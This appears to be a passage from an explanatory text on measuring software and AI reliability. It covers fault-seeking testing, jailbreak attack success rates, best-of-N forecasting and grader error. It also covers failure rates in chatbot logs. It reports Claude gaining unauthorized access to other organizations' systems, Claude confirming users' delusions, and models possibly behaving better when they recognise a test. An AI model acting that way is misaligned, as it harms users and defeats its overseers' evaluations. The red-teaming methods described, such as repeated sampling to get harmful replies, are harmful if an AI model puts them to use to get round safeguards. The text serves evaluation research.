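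A thousand operational tests have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of finding the common fault and a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the rare one. A thousand fault-seeking tests have a 1% chance of finding the common fault and are practically certain to find the rare one, but fixing the rare fault lowers the failure rate only from 1,000.1 to 1,000 per million uses.

Now suppose a failure from the common fault does 1 unit of harm, perhaps because a user has to reload a page, and a failure from the rare fault does 100,000 units. The rare fault causes only 0.1 failures per million uses, but that amounts to 10,000 units of harm, ten times the total from the common fault.

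| Expected result per million uses | Before testing | After 1,000 operational tests and fixes | After 1,000 fault-seeking tests and fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures from the common fault | 1,000 | 368 | 990 |
| Failures from the rare fault | 0.1 | 0.1 | almost 0 |
| Total cost if all failures cost 1 unit | 1,000 | 368 | 990 |
| Total cost if rare-fault failures cost 100,000 units | 11,000 | 10,370 | 990 |

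If all failures do equal harm, operational testing is much better. With the unequal harms, it removes only about 6% of the expected harm, while fault-seeking testing removes 91%. At these detection rates, fault-seeking testing is better when a failure from the rare fault does more than about 6,200 times as much harm as one from the common fault.

Frankl and colleagues deliberately left the consequences of failure out of their model. They suggested applying the model separately to each level of severity, so that many trivial failures don't outweigh a few disasters. Although Hamlet and Taylor criticized partition testing, they thought it was the only way to look for catastrophic failures that may be too rare to show up before it is too late.

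### What researchers measured on real programs

The example matters in practice because real faults differ widely in how much trouble they cause, as records from IBM show. In 1984, Adams studied whether customers should install fixes for known faults before those faults caused them trouble. Installing a fix takes work, and a fix can introduce a new fault. He estimated that most of the benefit came from fixing a relatively small number of faults that caused frequent problems and showed up early in the software's service life. He thought the typical customer would do better to leave most faults found later alone until they caused a problem. The faults in the previous section that each caused an error only once in 5,000 years come from the same research.

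*What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* reports Adams's finding that a small proportion of hidden faults causes most failures in operation. It adds that, in two releases of a major system, almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that then had almost no faults in operation. A manager who used the number of faults found in testing to predict which modules would trouble users would therefore have picked the wrong ones. These modules may have had few faults in operation because testers had already found them, so the result doesn't mean the testing was useless.

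*Random Testing versus Partition Testing* (2011), a small master's thesis study, compared two ways of choosing tests on the same program, which neither set of records does. Partition tests achieved better coverage of the program, an open-source application called Buddi, but the fault rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount. One program is too few to settle which method is better, and a non-significant result doesn't show that they are equally good.

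Better comparisons are scarce because, according to Frankl and colleagues, comparing delivered reliability directly would be prohibitively expensive. A company would have to run complete testing campaigns side by side and then measure the reliability of each resulting program. They recommended a cheaper check, in which large developers compare the effectiveness of tests chosen by their fault-seekers with that of tests drawn from the operational profile. They didn't think anyone should rely on fault-seekers' own opinion of their skill.

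### Why operational testing slows down, and an adaptive remedy

Operational testing has steeply diminishing returns. If a fault affects a share r of uses, the next operational test has a chance r of finding it, and fixing it lowers the failure rate by r. The expected improvement from that test is therefore r². A fault that is ten times rarer is a tenth as likely to be found by each test, and fixing it helps a tenth as much, so the expected improvement is a hundredth as large.

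In the two-fault example, once the programmers have fixed the common fault, a tester needs about 30 million operational tests for a 95% chance of triggering the rare one. Mitchell (2001), in *A Software Reliability Model Combining Representative and Directed Testing*, argues more generally that tests representing real use become less effective at improving a program over time. Fault-seeking may then be the only practical way to improve the program further, but it cannot show how reliable the program has become, and it may still miss remaining faults.

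Frankl and colleagues show that with faults of three different sizes, the best choice can change from fault-seeking to operational testing and back again as the number of tests grows. Knowing when to switch would help, but the right times depend on which faults are left, and the tester doesn't know that.

Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo designed an adaptive method called RELAI testing, short for "reliability assessment and improvement". The tester starts with strata and an estimate of how often each occurs in use. As results come in, the method assigns more tests to the strata estimated to contribute most to failures in use. It also updates its estimate of the program's overall reliability as programmers remove faults.

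Suppose a first round of tests gives these invented results.

| Stratum | Share of use | Failures in first round | Estimated contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 94.99% | 0 in 500 tests | 0 |
| Unusual | 5% | 4 in 100 tests | 0.2% |
| Bizarre | 0.01% | 30 in 100 tests | 0.003% |

A tester who wanted as many failures as possible would go back to the bizarre inputs, and an operational tester would spend 95% of the next round on routine ones. An adaptive tester would put many more tests into the unusual stratum, because its failures affect the most users. She would still have to test the routine stratum, because by the rule of three, 500 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, which would affect more users than all the failures found so far.

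The estimated contributions are only as accurate as the operational profile, and they weight every failure equally. If failures on bizarre inputs are 1,000 times as harmful as the others, the tester should multiply that stratum's contribution by 1,000, which would move it to the top of the list.

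## What the results of adversarial search measure

Testers who search ordinary software for faults produce a list of faults. Red teams working on language models often also report an attack success rate, which other people use to rank models, rank attacks or judge whether a fix worked. This percentage needs more evidence than a list does, because readers expect it to hold for attacks the team didn't try.

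### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, compare the rate to a survival rate in a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug live for three years, doctors care because they expect something similar for future patients. For a red team's 65% to mean anything comparable, the team has to settle four things:

- The goals are the harmful things attackers want from the model, and how often each comes up. Testers sample them by writing or collecting harmful requests.
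- The conditions cover what attackers know and may do, such as whether they can develop an attack on the target model itself or only on a different one.
- The success criterion is the rule for what counts as a harmful reply. A grader applies it, with some errors.
- The aggregation is the way of turning many attempts at one goal into a single verdict.

If two studies differ on any of these, their rates may estimate different quantities, and a larger sample won't make them comparable. Comparing three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one has the same problem.

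Published "attack success rates" are commonly shares of goals achieved, often with several tries at each, rather than shares of attacks that worked. This aggregation is easy to overlook, partly because of the name. In one published comparison, a new attack method scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new method had 392 replies per goal to choose from and the established one had only one. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

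To find out how much the extra tries contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the new method's experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They took 100 harmful requests and 49 settings of the controls for randomness in replies, and collected 49 replies to every request in each setting. The success rate stayed near 20% when they counted one reply per request, except at the highest values of temperature, the main randomness control. But the rate rose with randomness when they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 replies succeeded.

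More randomness can raise the share of requests that succeed at least once in many tries without changing the success rate on one try. Suppose there are ten requests and that, with little randomness, two always succeed and eight never do. The success rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. Now suppose that, with more randomness, each request succeeds 20% of the time. The one-try rate is still 20%, but after 49 tries nearly every request has succeeded at least once. The average chance of success is the same in both cases, but with more randomness, fewer requests have practically no chance.

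Repeating plain requests many times can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another published study and sent each one, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times at a very high temperature. They got a harmful reply at least once for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and most had stayed below 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but if an attack does no better than simple repetition, its success rate is little evidence that the method itself helps.

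The effect also occurs at ordinary temperatures. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 at a common default setting. With one reply per request, none of the three graders counted any successes. With 100 replies per request, one grader counted all 50 requests as successes and another counted half. This matters for safety as well as for statistics, because any user can keep asking.

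The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. In the same study, one method led another by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 replies per goal and the other could use only one. When both were limited to five, the first method trailed by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues had also changed how the first method searched, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

### Harmless goals and unreliable graders

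Even when two studies count attempts in the same way, their requests may not represent the harm they are meant to test. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused included a question about how paid subscriptions work on adult websites, which a model could answer without breaking any reasonable rule. They also checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that one clearly asked for a violation, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that OpenAI's models failed to enforce the company's policy.

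The choice of grader can change the measured success rate far more than the choice of attack does. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one family of attacks reached 96% of its goals according to a keyword grader, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A language model that graded how specific and convincing the replies were put the figure at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only repeated the request.

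Researchers often don't define harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading model. The reviewers then ran eight graders from this literature on the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. With one grader, it was 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while with another it was 3.5% and 7.7%, so the two graders can't both be right about which model is weaker. A single human annotator, who was one of the researchers, found hardly any difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. Because no one else labeled the replies, her labels are a reference point rather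 than ground truth.

A grader can create a difference between models even if it is equally accurate on both. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of harmful replies the grader catches, and f the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then, on average,

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each give harmful replies 50% of the time, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. If the grader catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second model, the measured rate is 60%. The models would appear to differ by 14 points even though they are equally safe. To detect this error, researchers have to check the grader separately on each model, which they rarely do.

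### What a clean test and a single failure are worth

Suppose the goals, conditions, criterion and aggregation are settled, and the red team tries 520 prompts and finds no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much that result should change someone's mind. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security firm, and such firms have an interest in how people value red teaming, but the argument is mostly arithmetic that anyone can check.

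The calculation compares two hypotheses. Either the model is risky and fails on a share p of the prompts, or it is acceptable and fails half as often. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the model is risky, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds of "risky" by this ratio gives the new odds. For n independent prompts without a failure, the ratio is

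[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

For exactly one failure in n prompts, the likelihood ratio of the risky model to the safer one is 2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹, where p is the risky model's chance of failing on any given prompt. The factor of 2 reflects that the risky model is twice as likely to fail on each prompt.

The table applies these formulas to a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The results are for someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test.

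| Failure rate if risky | Failure rate if acceptable | Chance of "risky" after no failures | Chance of "risky" after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |

A clean test is strong evidence that a model is safe when failures are common, but it is almost worthless when they are rare, because a risky model would probably have passed too. Even when failures are rare, finding a single one nearly doubles the odds that the model is risky.

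A clean test and a single failure carry equal weight, in opposite directions, when p is about ln(2)/n, which is 1 in 750 for 520 prompts. The failure is stronger evidence at lower rates, and the clean test is stronger at higher rates. Kaur notes that at a rate of 1 in 100 the clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate both results favour the acceptable hypothesis, as the first row of the table shows. A risky model would have failed about five times. One failure counts against the model only if p is below about 1 in 375, so the clean test outweighs an opposing failure only when p is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

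Kaur uses the same formula to calculate how many prompts a clean test needs. To cut the odds of "risky" to a tenth, testers need 458 prompts if p is 1 in 100, and about 46,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. As with the 3/n rule, the number grows in inverse proportion to the rate. A clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot even halve the odds if p is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger sets of prompts and look for other kinds of evidence.

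### Attacks that also beat safe models

The same reasoning explains why skilled red teamers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Let q₁ be the probability that a whole red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. A failed campaign then gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Kaur expresses this in bits, where one bit is a halving or doubling of the odds, so the campaign provides log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits of evidence. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe would now put the chance that it is unsafe at 10%. If the risky failure rate were 1 in 1,000, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence.

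Now suppose q₁ is still 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85. A failure multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, which is 0.58 bits of evidence. The chance that the model is unsafe falls only from 50% to 40%. Five independent failures give 2.92 bits, less than one failure of the first campaign. A success multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, compared with nine for the first campaign. Both campaigns have a 90% success rate against unsafe models, so that rate alone isn't enough to distinguish a useful test from a nearly useless one.

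These values are invented, and real ones are hard to get. To measure q₁, a team has to run its campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model that really is acceptable. If the model under test recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, the campaign is less likely to succeed against it than against the reference model, so a failed campaign is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

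An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial, not 100 independent ones. A second trial has to start over with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes.

When a developer samples several replies to each prompt, the share of prompts that produce a harmful reply can differ from the share of replies that are harmful. Kaur cites the safety document for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported harmful replies on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all. The rate per reply was therefore between 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful reply, and 1.2%, if all five replies to each were harmful. The rate per reply is the one that matters to users, but it can't be calculated from the published count.

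### A clean test on the wrong inputs

This assumes that the test prompts come from the distribution the tester cares about. When they don't, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

Failure-free trials on one distribution can't by themselves rule out a high failure rate on another, however many there are. Suppose a model fails on every input in some region A and nowhere else, and A accounts for one in a million draws from the test distribution Q but 99% of draws from the distribution in use, P. A tester who draws 520 prompts from Q has a 99.95% chance of seeing no failures, yet the model will fail on 99% of real requests. The same problem arises with any number of trials, because A can be arbitrarily rare under Q and arbitrarily common under P.

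To put an upper limit on the failure rate in use, the tester has to assume how P and Q are related. For example, if no input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test. If 520 test prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.57% on Q, and therefore 5.7% on P. But the assumption fails if users send even one kind of request that the test leaves out.

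To measure how much test prompts differ from real queries, Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Measured by shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 between test prompts and 0.057 between test prompts and real queries. A neural network that compares meanings gave nearly the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055. The two test sets also differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries, so combining them wouldn't reproduce real use.

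Requests for help with crimes are unlikely to resemble ordinary chatbot traffic. Kaur acknowledges that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly represents ordinary use, and that the test sets could differ greatly from it and still resemble what real attackers send. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Similar wording is also only a rough guide to whether a model will fail on the same prompts.

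### Measuring the attacker's effort

Someone who wants a model to do harm won't stop at the number of prompts used in a test. Security researchers have therefore tried to measure how much work a successful attack takes. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) started from the reliability theory that Littlewood also used in his work with Strigini. Reliability engineers count failures per hour of operation, but hours are the wrong unit for security because even a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it.

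They proposed replacing time with effort, a combination of the attacker's money, hours, skill and experience. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. Effort also covers attacks in which time plays no part. When someone offers an employee a bribe, the chance of success depends on the size of the bribe and not on how long it takes to offer.

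It is harder to say how the risk changes as attackers keep going. It may fall because they try their most promising ideas first, or rise because they learn from what didn't work. It may stay roughly constant if the owner faces a stream of different attackers who each give up early. Littlewood and colleagues thought the first two effects might also cancel out, and that only experiments could show what happens. Even unlimited effort might not guarantee a breach, in which case R(e) never falls to zero.

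They also saw why testing on an operational profile works poorly against attackers. A telephone switch's callers don't change their habits because a call went through, but attackers abandon methods that fail and invent ones that neither they nor the owner had thought of before. The profile therefore changes in response to the defence, and a measurement of how often today's attacks succeed goes out of date.

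Littlewood and colleagues suggested having "tame" attackers target a system and recording what they did. Some of these researchers worked with a team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden on a first trial, which Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues describe in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*. *Security intrusion process* (1997) reports a more realistic experiment, in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded their activity.

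*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) proposes, based on these and similar experiments, that an attack has three phases. Attackers first learn about the system and rarely succeed. They then work through standard methods and succeed much more often. When those run out, they have to invent new ones, and success becomes rare again. In the middle phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so the risk of a breach stayed constant from hour to hour.

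This is the pattern that ordinary reliability models assume, so Jonsson and Olovsson thought those models might work for security too. But the pattern applies only to the standard phase. The owner of a well-defended system has presumably blocked the standard methods and worries about people who invent new ones. Breaches by new methods are too rare to reveal much of a pattern. Students may also behave differently from criminals or spies.

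Later researchers tried to predict the effort instead of observing it. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) estimates the expected time to break into a component from its known, visible vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill. The researchers used the model to help estimate how much a set of improvements would reduce the risk to an industrial control system.

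### How success grows with the number of attempts

For a language model, attempts are a crude measure of effort, but they are easy to count. The share of harmful requests that haven't succeeded after N attempts is then a security function of the kind Littlewood proposed, averaged over the requests. Automated tools can make thousands of attempts, so researchers have plotted this function in a way the Swedish experimenters couldn't.

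Some requests are more likely than others to succeed on each attempt. The easy ones succeed early and the harder ones remain, so each further attempt succeeds on a smaller share of the remaining requests, even if the attacker's skill and effort stay the same. If every request had the same chance q of succeeding on each attempt, that share would stay constant, and the fraction still unbroken after N attempts would shrink exponentially, as (1 − q)ᴺ.

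Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If S(N) is the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, a test with n attempts per request then gives the forecast

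S(N) ≈ S(n) × (n/N)^α.

The exponent α is smaller when more requests have a close-to-zero chance of success on each attempt, and a smaller α means the share of unbroken requests falls more slowly. Suppose 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.5. After 1,000 attempts, the forecast share is 0.2 × 10^−0.5, or about 6%, so the forecast attack success rate rises from 80% to 94%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with twelve combinations of attack, model and grader. Using 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler forecast that takes each request's observed success rate at face value was off by 12 points. It wrongly assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed.

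The same formula can be solved for the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In three cases, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to forecast how many it would take to break 95% of the requests. They forecast 466, 382 and 197, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. This number is probably more useful to a security team than a success rate at an arbitrary number of attempts. It also avoids the problem that rankings by success rate can change with the number of attempts. In one of their comparisons, the attack that was behind on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

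Biroli (2026) disputes the formula in *Escaping Alignment*, arguing that the exponent grows with the number of attempts. In his experiments it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. If he is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent overstates a model's resistance to long attacks. Biroli fitted his own statistical model to data from up to 100 attempts and used it to forecast the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000. He tested this on two AI models, and his forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the method of Feng and colleagues.

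Some researchers had also reported that after many attempts, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded starts to fall exponentially. Biroli attributes this to small sets of requests. Once nearly every request has succeeded, the curve follows the single hardest one, which has a constant chance of success on each attempt. A larger set would delay the change. He used 400 requests, so a curve fitted to a few dozen would probably show it much earlier.

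Biroli tested only small open models, and his figures depend heavily on the grader. People who checked a sample of the replies without knowing the graders' verdicts judged 14% of those flagged by one grader to be harmful, and 79% of those flagged by a stricter grader. The forecasts held up with both graders, so the shape of the curve is better supported than its height. Both forecasting methods also assume that attempts are independent, so they don't cover an attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts. Littlewood and colleagues expected the risk to rise in that case. Forecasting from hundreds of attempts to the billions of requests a deployed model receives is a separate problem.

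### Finding faults without a rate

Many red teams don't need any of this, because they are trying to find faults and get them fixed. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism and value it for turning up problems that nobody had thought to look for. A random sample of goals is a poor way to find such problems.

A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful output. If a procedure would falsely report such a failure only 1 time in 100, Kaur puts the likelihood ratio for a finding at 100. A clean result has a ratio close to 1 on this question, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does would usually pass too.

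To fix a failure, the developer needs the exact prompt and settings, some idea of how often the failure recurs when someone repeats them, and a person to confirm that the reply is harmful. It doesn't matter for this purpose how the team chose its prompts or how many it tried. If one team finds five serious failures in 50 attempts and another finds the same five in 5,000, their success rates differ a hundredfold, but the developer has the same five failures to fix.

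To decide which failures to fix first, the developer still has to weigh them by harm and frequency of use, as with faults in ordinary software. The red team can supply only part of that information. The developer also needs a failure rate to claim that the repaired model is safer than the old one or than a competitor's. Rerunning the five prompts shows whether the fixes worked on those prompts but, as Hamlet and Taylor pointed out about ordinary software, gives little evidence about everything else.

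## Failure rates observed in the logs of deployed AI systems

Once a chatbot is in public use, its developer can grade a random sample of real conversations from the logs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates from live use. Developers can also compare such rates with forecasts they made before release. But the rates often measure something other than how often replies break a rule, and most depend on a language model's judgement.

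### How YouTube and Facebook measure harmful views

Social media companies faced a similar problem with harmful posts. At first they mainly published how many posts they had removed. That number goes up both when users post more harmful material and when the company gets better at finding it. It also counts a video that nobody watched the same as one with a million views.

In 2021, YouTube began publishing its "violative view rate", the share of all views that go to videos breaking its rules. The company samples views at random, and reviewers check the videos. For the last quarter of 2020, the rate was 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, calls the same kind of measure "prevalence". It estimated that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020. Both figures are usage-weighted failure rates for each platform's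 whole moderation effort, including its human moderators.

Human reviewers can do this work because the rates are fairly high. At YouTube's rate, a sample of 10,000 views contains about 17 violations. If a chatbot fails on 5 turns in 100,000, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it, reviewers would have to read about 340,000 turns to find 17 failures. Meta's samples contain too few views of rare material, such as terrorist propaganda, for a precise estimate, so it publishes an upper limit instead. Chatbot developers have mostly turned to automated graders, partly because of the volume and partly because privacy rules limit which conversations staff may read.

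### Signs of distress in ChatGPT's traffic

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
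| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI describes these figures as initial estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It doesn't say how many messages it sampled, name the grader or publish the grader's error rates. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count those users more than once.

These figures describe part of ChatGPT's operational profile, not its failure rate, because a user in crisis may get an excellent reply. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often the model replies badly in such conversations, and for live traffic OpenAI published only how much that had changed. After an update to GPT-5, then the default model, replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines became about 65% less common in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and in those about suicide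 and self-harm, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance.

A 65% drop is compatible with very different levels of risk. If 20% of replies to messages showing signs of psychosis or mania were inadequate before the update, the rate would have fallen from 20 to 7 inadequate replies per million messages of all kinds. If only 2% were inadequate, it would have fallen from 2 to 0.7.

OpenAI also ran the old and new versions on sets of more than 1,000 conversations each, chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. On these sets, the share of replies that fell short went from 73% to 8% for mental health (a drop of 89%), from 23% to 9% for suicide and self-harm (61%), and from 50% to 3% for emotional reliance (94%). Compared with live traffic, these hard tests showed a much bigger improvement for mental health, a somewhat bigger one for emotional reliance and a slightly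 smaller one for suicide and self-harm. They correctly showed that the new version was better, but did not reliably predict how much better it would be in use.

Clinicians don't always agree on what counts as a bad reply. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. An automated grader trained to match one clinician would presumably disagree with another about as often as the clinicians disagree among themselves.

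### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with a user too readily. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment. In one pattern, users believed a conspiracy was stalking them and Claude agreed, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In another, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, which users appeared to send unchanged.

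The sample was 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation, taken as a whole, as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment.

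The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think both rates are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

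The 0.076% measures something different from OpenAI's nearly identical 0.07% for psychosis and mania. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness in a given week, however well ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude behaved badly, whether or not the user was ill, so their figure is much closer to a failure rate.

This failure rate is for a service rather than a single model, since about 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the rest used other models. The rate also depends heavily on what people talk about. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. If software's share of traffic fell, the overall rate would rise even if Claude's behavior didn't change.

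This makes trends hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate or severe potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around that time, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

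### Why the unit matters

As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people have 400,000 conversations with a chatbot in one week. Those conversations contain 4 million turns, and the chatbot fails on 200 of them. The failure rate per turn is 5 in 100,000, but the rates per conversation and per user depend on how the failures are spread.

| Where the 200 failures occur | Per 100,000 turns | Per 100,000 conversations | Per 100,000 users |
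|---|---|---|---|
| One each for 200 users | 5 | 50 | 200 |
| Ten in each of 20 conversations, held by 10 users | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the first case, a journalist could report that the chatbot failed 1 user in 500 and the developer could report that it failed on 1 turn in 20,000, and both would be correct. In the second case, far fewer people are affected, but each gets 20 bad replies.

Real failures of this kind probably build up over many turns. The persecution narratives in the Claude study typically ran for 30 to 50 exchanges or more, with Claude confirming one suspicion after another. A grader that sees one turn at a time may rate each reply as only slightly too agreeable and miss the pattern. In describing work on ChatGPT's use of context, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be "spread across messages". A grader needs to see the whole conversation, and sometimes several conversations,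 to detect them.

OpenAI's figures give some indication of how concentrated such messages are. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of weekly users. If both estimates are right, an affected user sends about one message showing these signs in a week for every seven messages of any kind that an average user sends. For emotional attachment, the ratio is one to five. These ratios are rough because the figures are heavily rounded. This calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI included implicit signs when counting messages but only explicit ones when counting users.

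Rates per user also depend on the length of time measured, and a weekly rate alone isn't enough to work out a yearly one. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, and they are always the same people, the yearly rate is also 0.15%. If each user has an independent 0.15% chance every week, about 7.5% will show such signs at least once in a year.

The unit also affects how to sample. A tester who draws turns at random is 50 times as likely to pick a turn from a 100-turn conversation as from a 2-turn one. This sampling is correct for a rate per turn, but it would badly distort a rate per conversation if long conversations go wrong more often. If the tester takes many turns from the same conversation, those turns are not independent trials, so the usual confidence bounds are too narrow.

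The number of people matters most when a developer is deciding how many counsellors or crisis services to consult. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and 0.15% of them would be at least 1.2 million people a week. An engineer comparing two models on the same traffic may prefer the rate per turn, since it doesn't change merely because users have longer conversations.

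A failure rate calculated from logs can depend heavily on which transcripts are counted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a 2026 search of Anthropic's records for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same three incidents plus one that Anthropic had discovered in the meantime. The rate was 1 incident in 47,000 transcripts by the first count and 1 in 120 million by the second. Most of the extra transcripts came from work in which such a break-in was unlikely or impossible, so the second rate is almost useless for judging how Claude behaves when it has the opportunity.

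### When most flags are false

If a grader catches a share t of true failures and wrongly flags a share f of good turns, the measured failure rate is m = tα + f(1 − α), where α is the true failure rate.

Suppose 5 turns in 100,000 are true failures, and the grader catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1 good turn in 10,000. In 100,000 turns, it correctly flags 4 and wrongly flags about 10. The measured failure rate is then about 14 per 100,000, nearly three times the true rate, and about 70% of the flags are false. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false flags because a grader that flagged less readily would miss too many real failures.

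Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening. It solves the formula above for the true rate:

α = (m − f)/(t − f).

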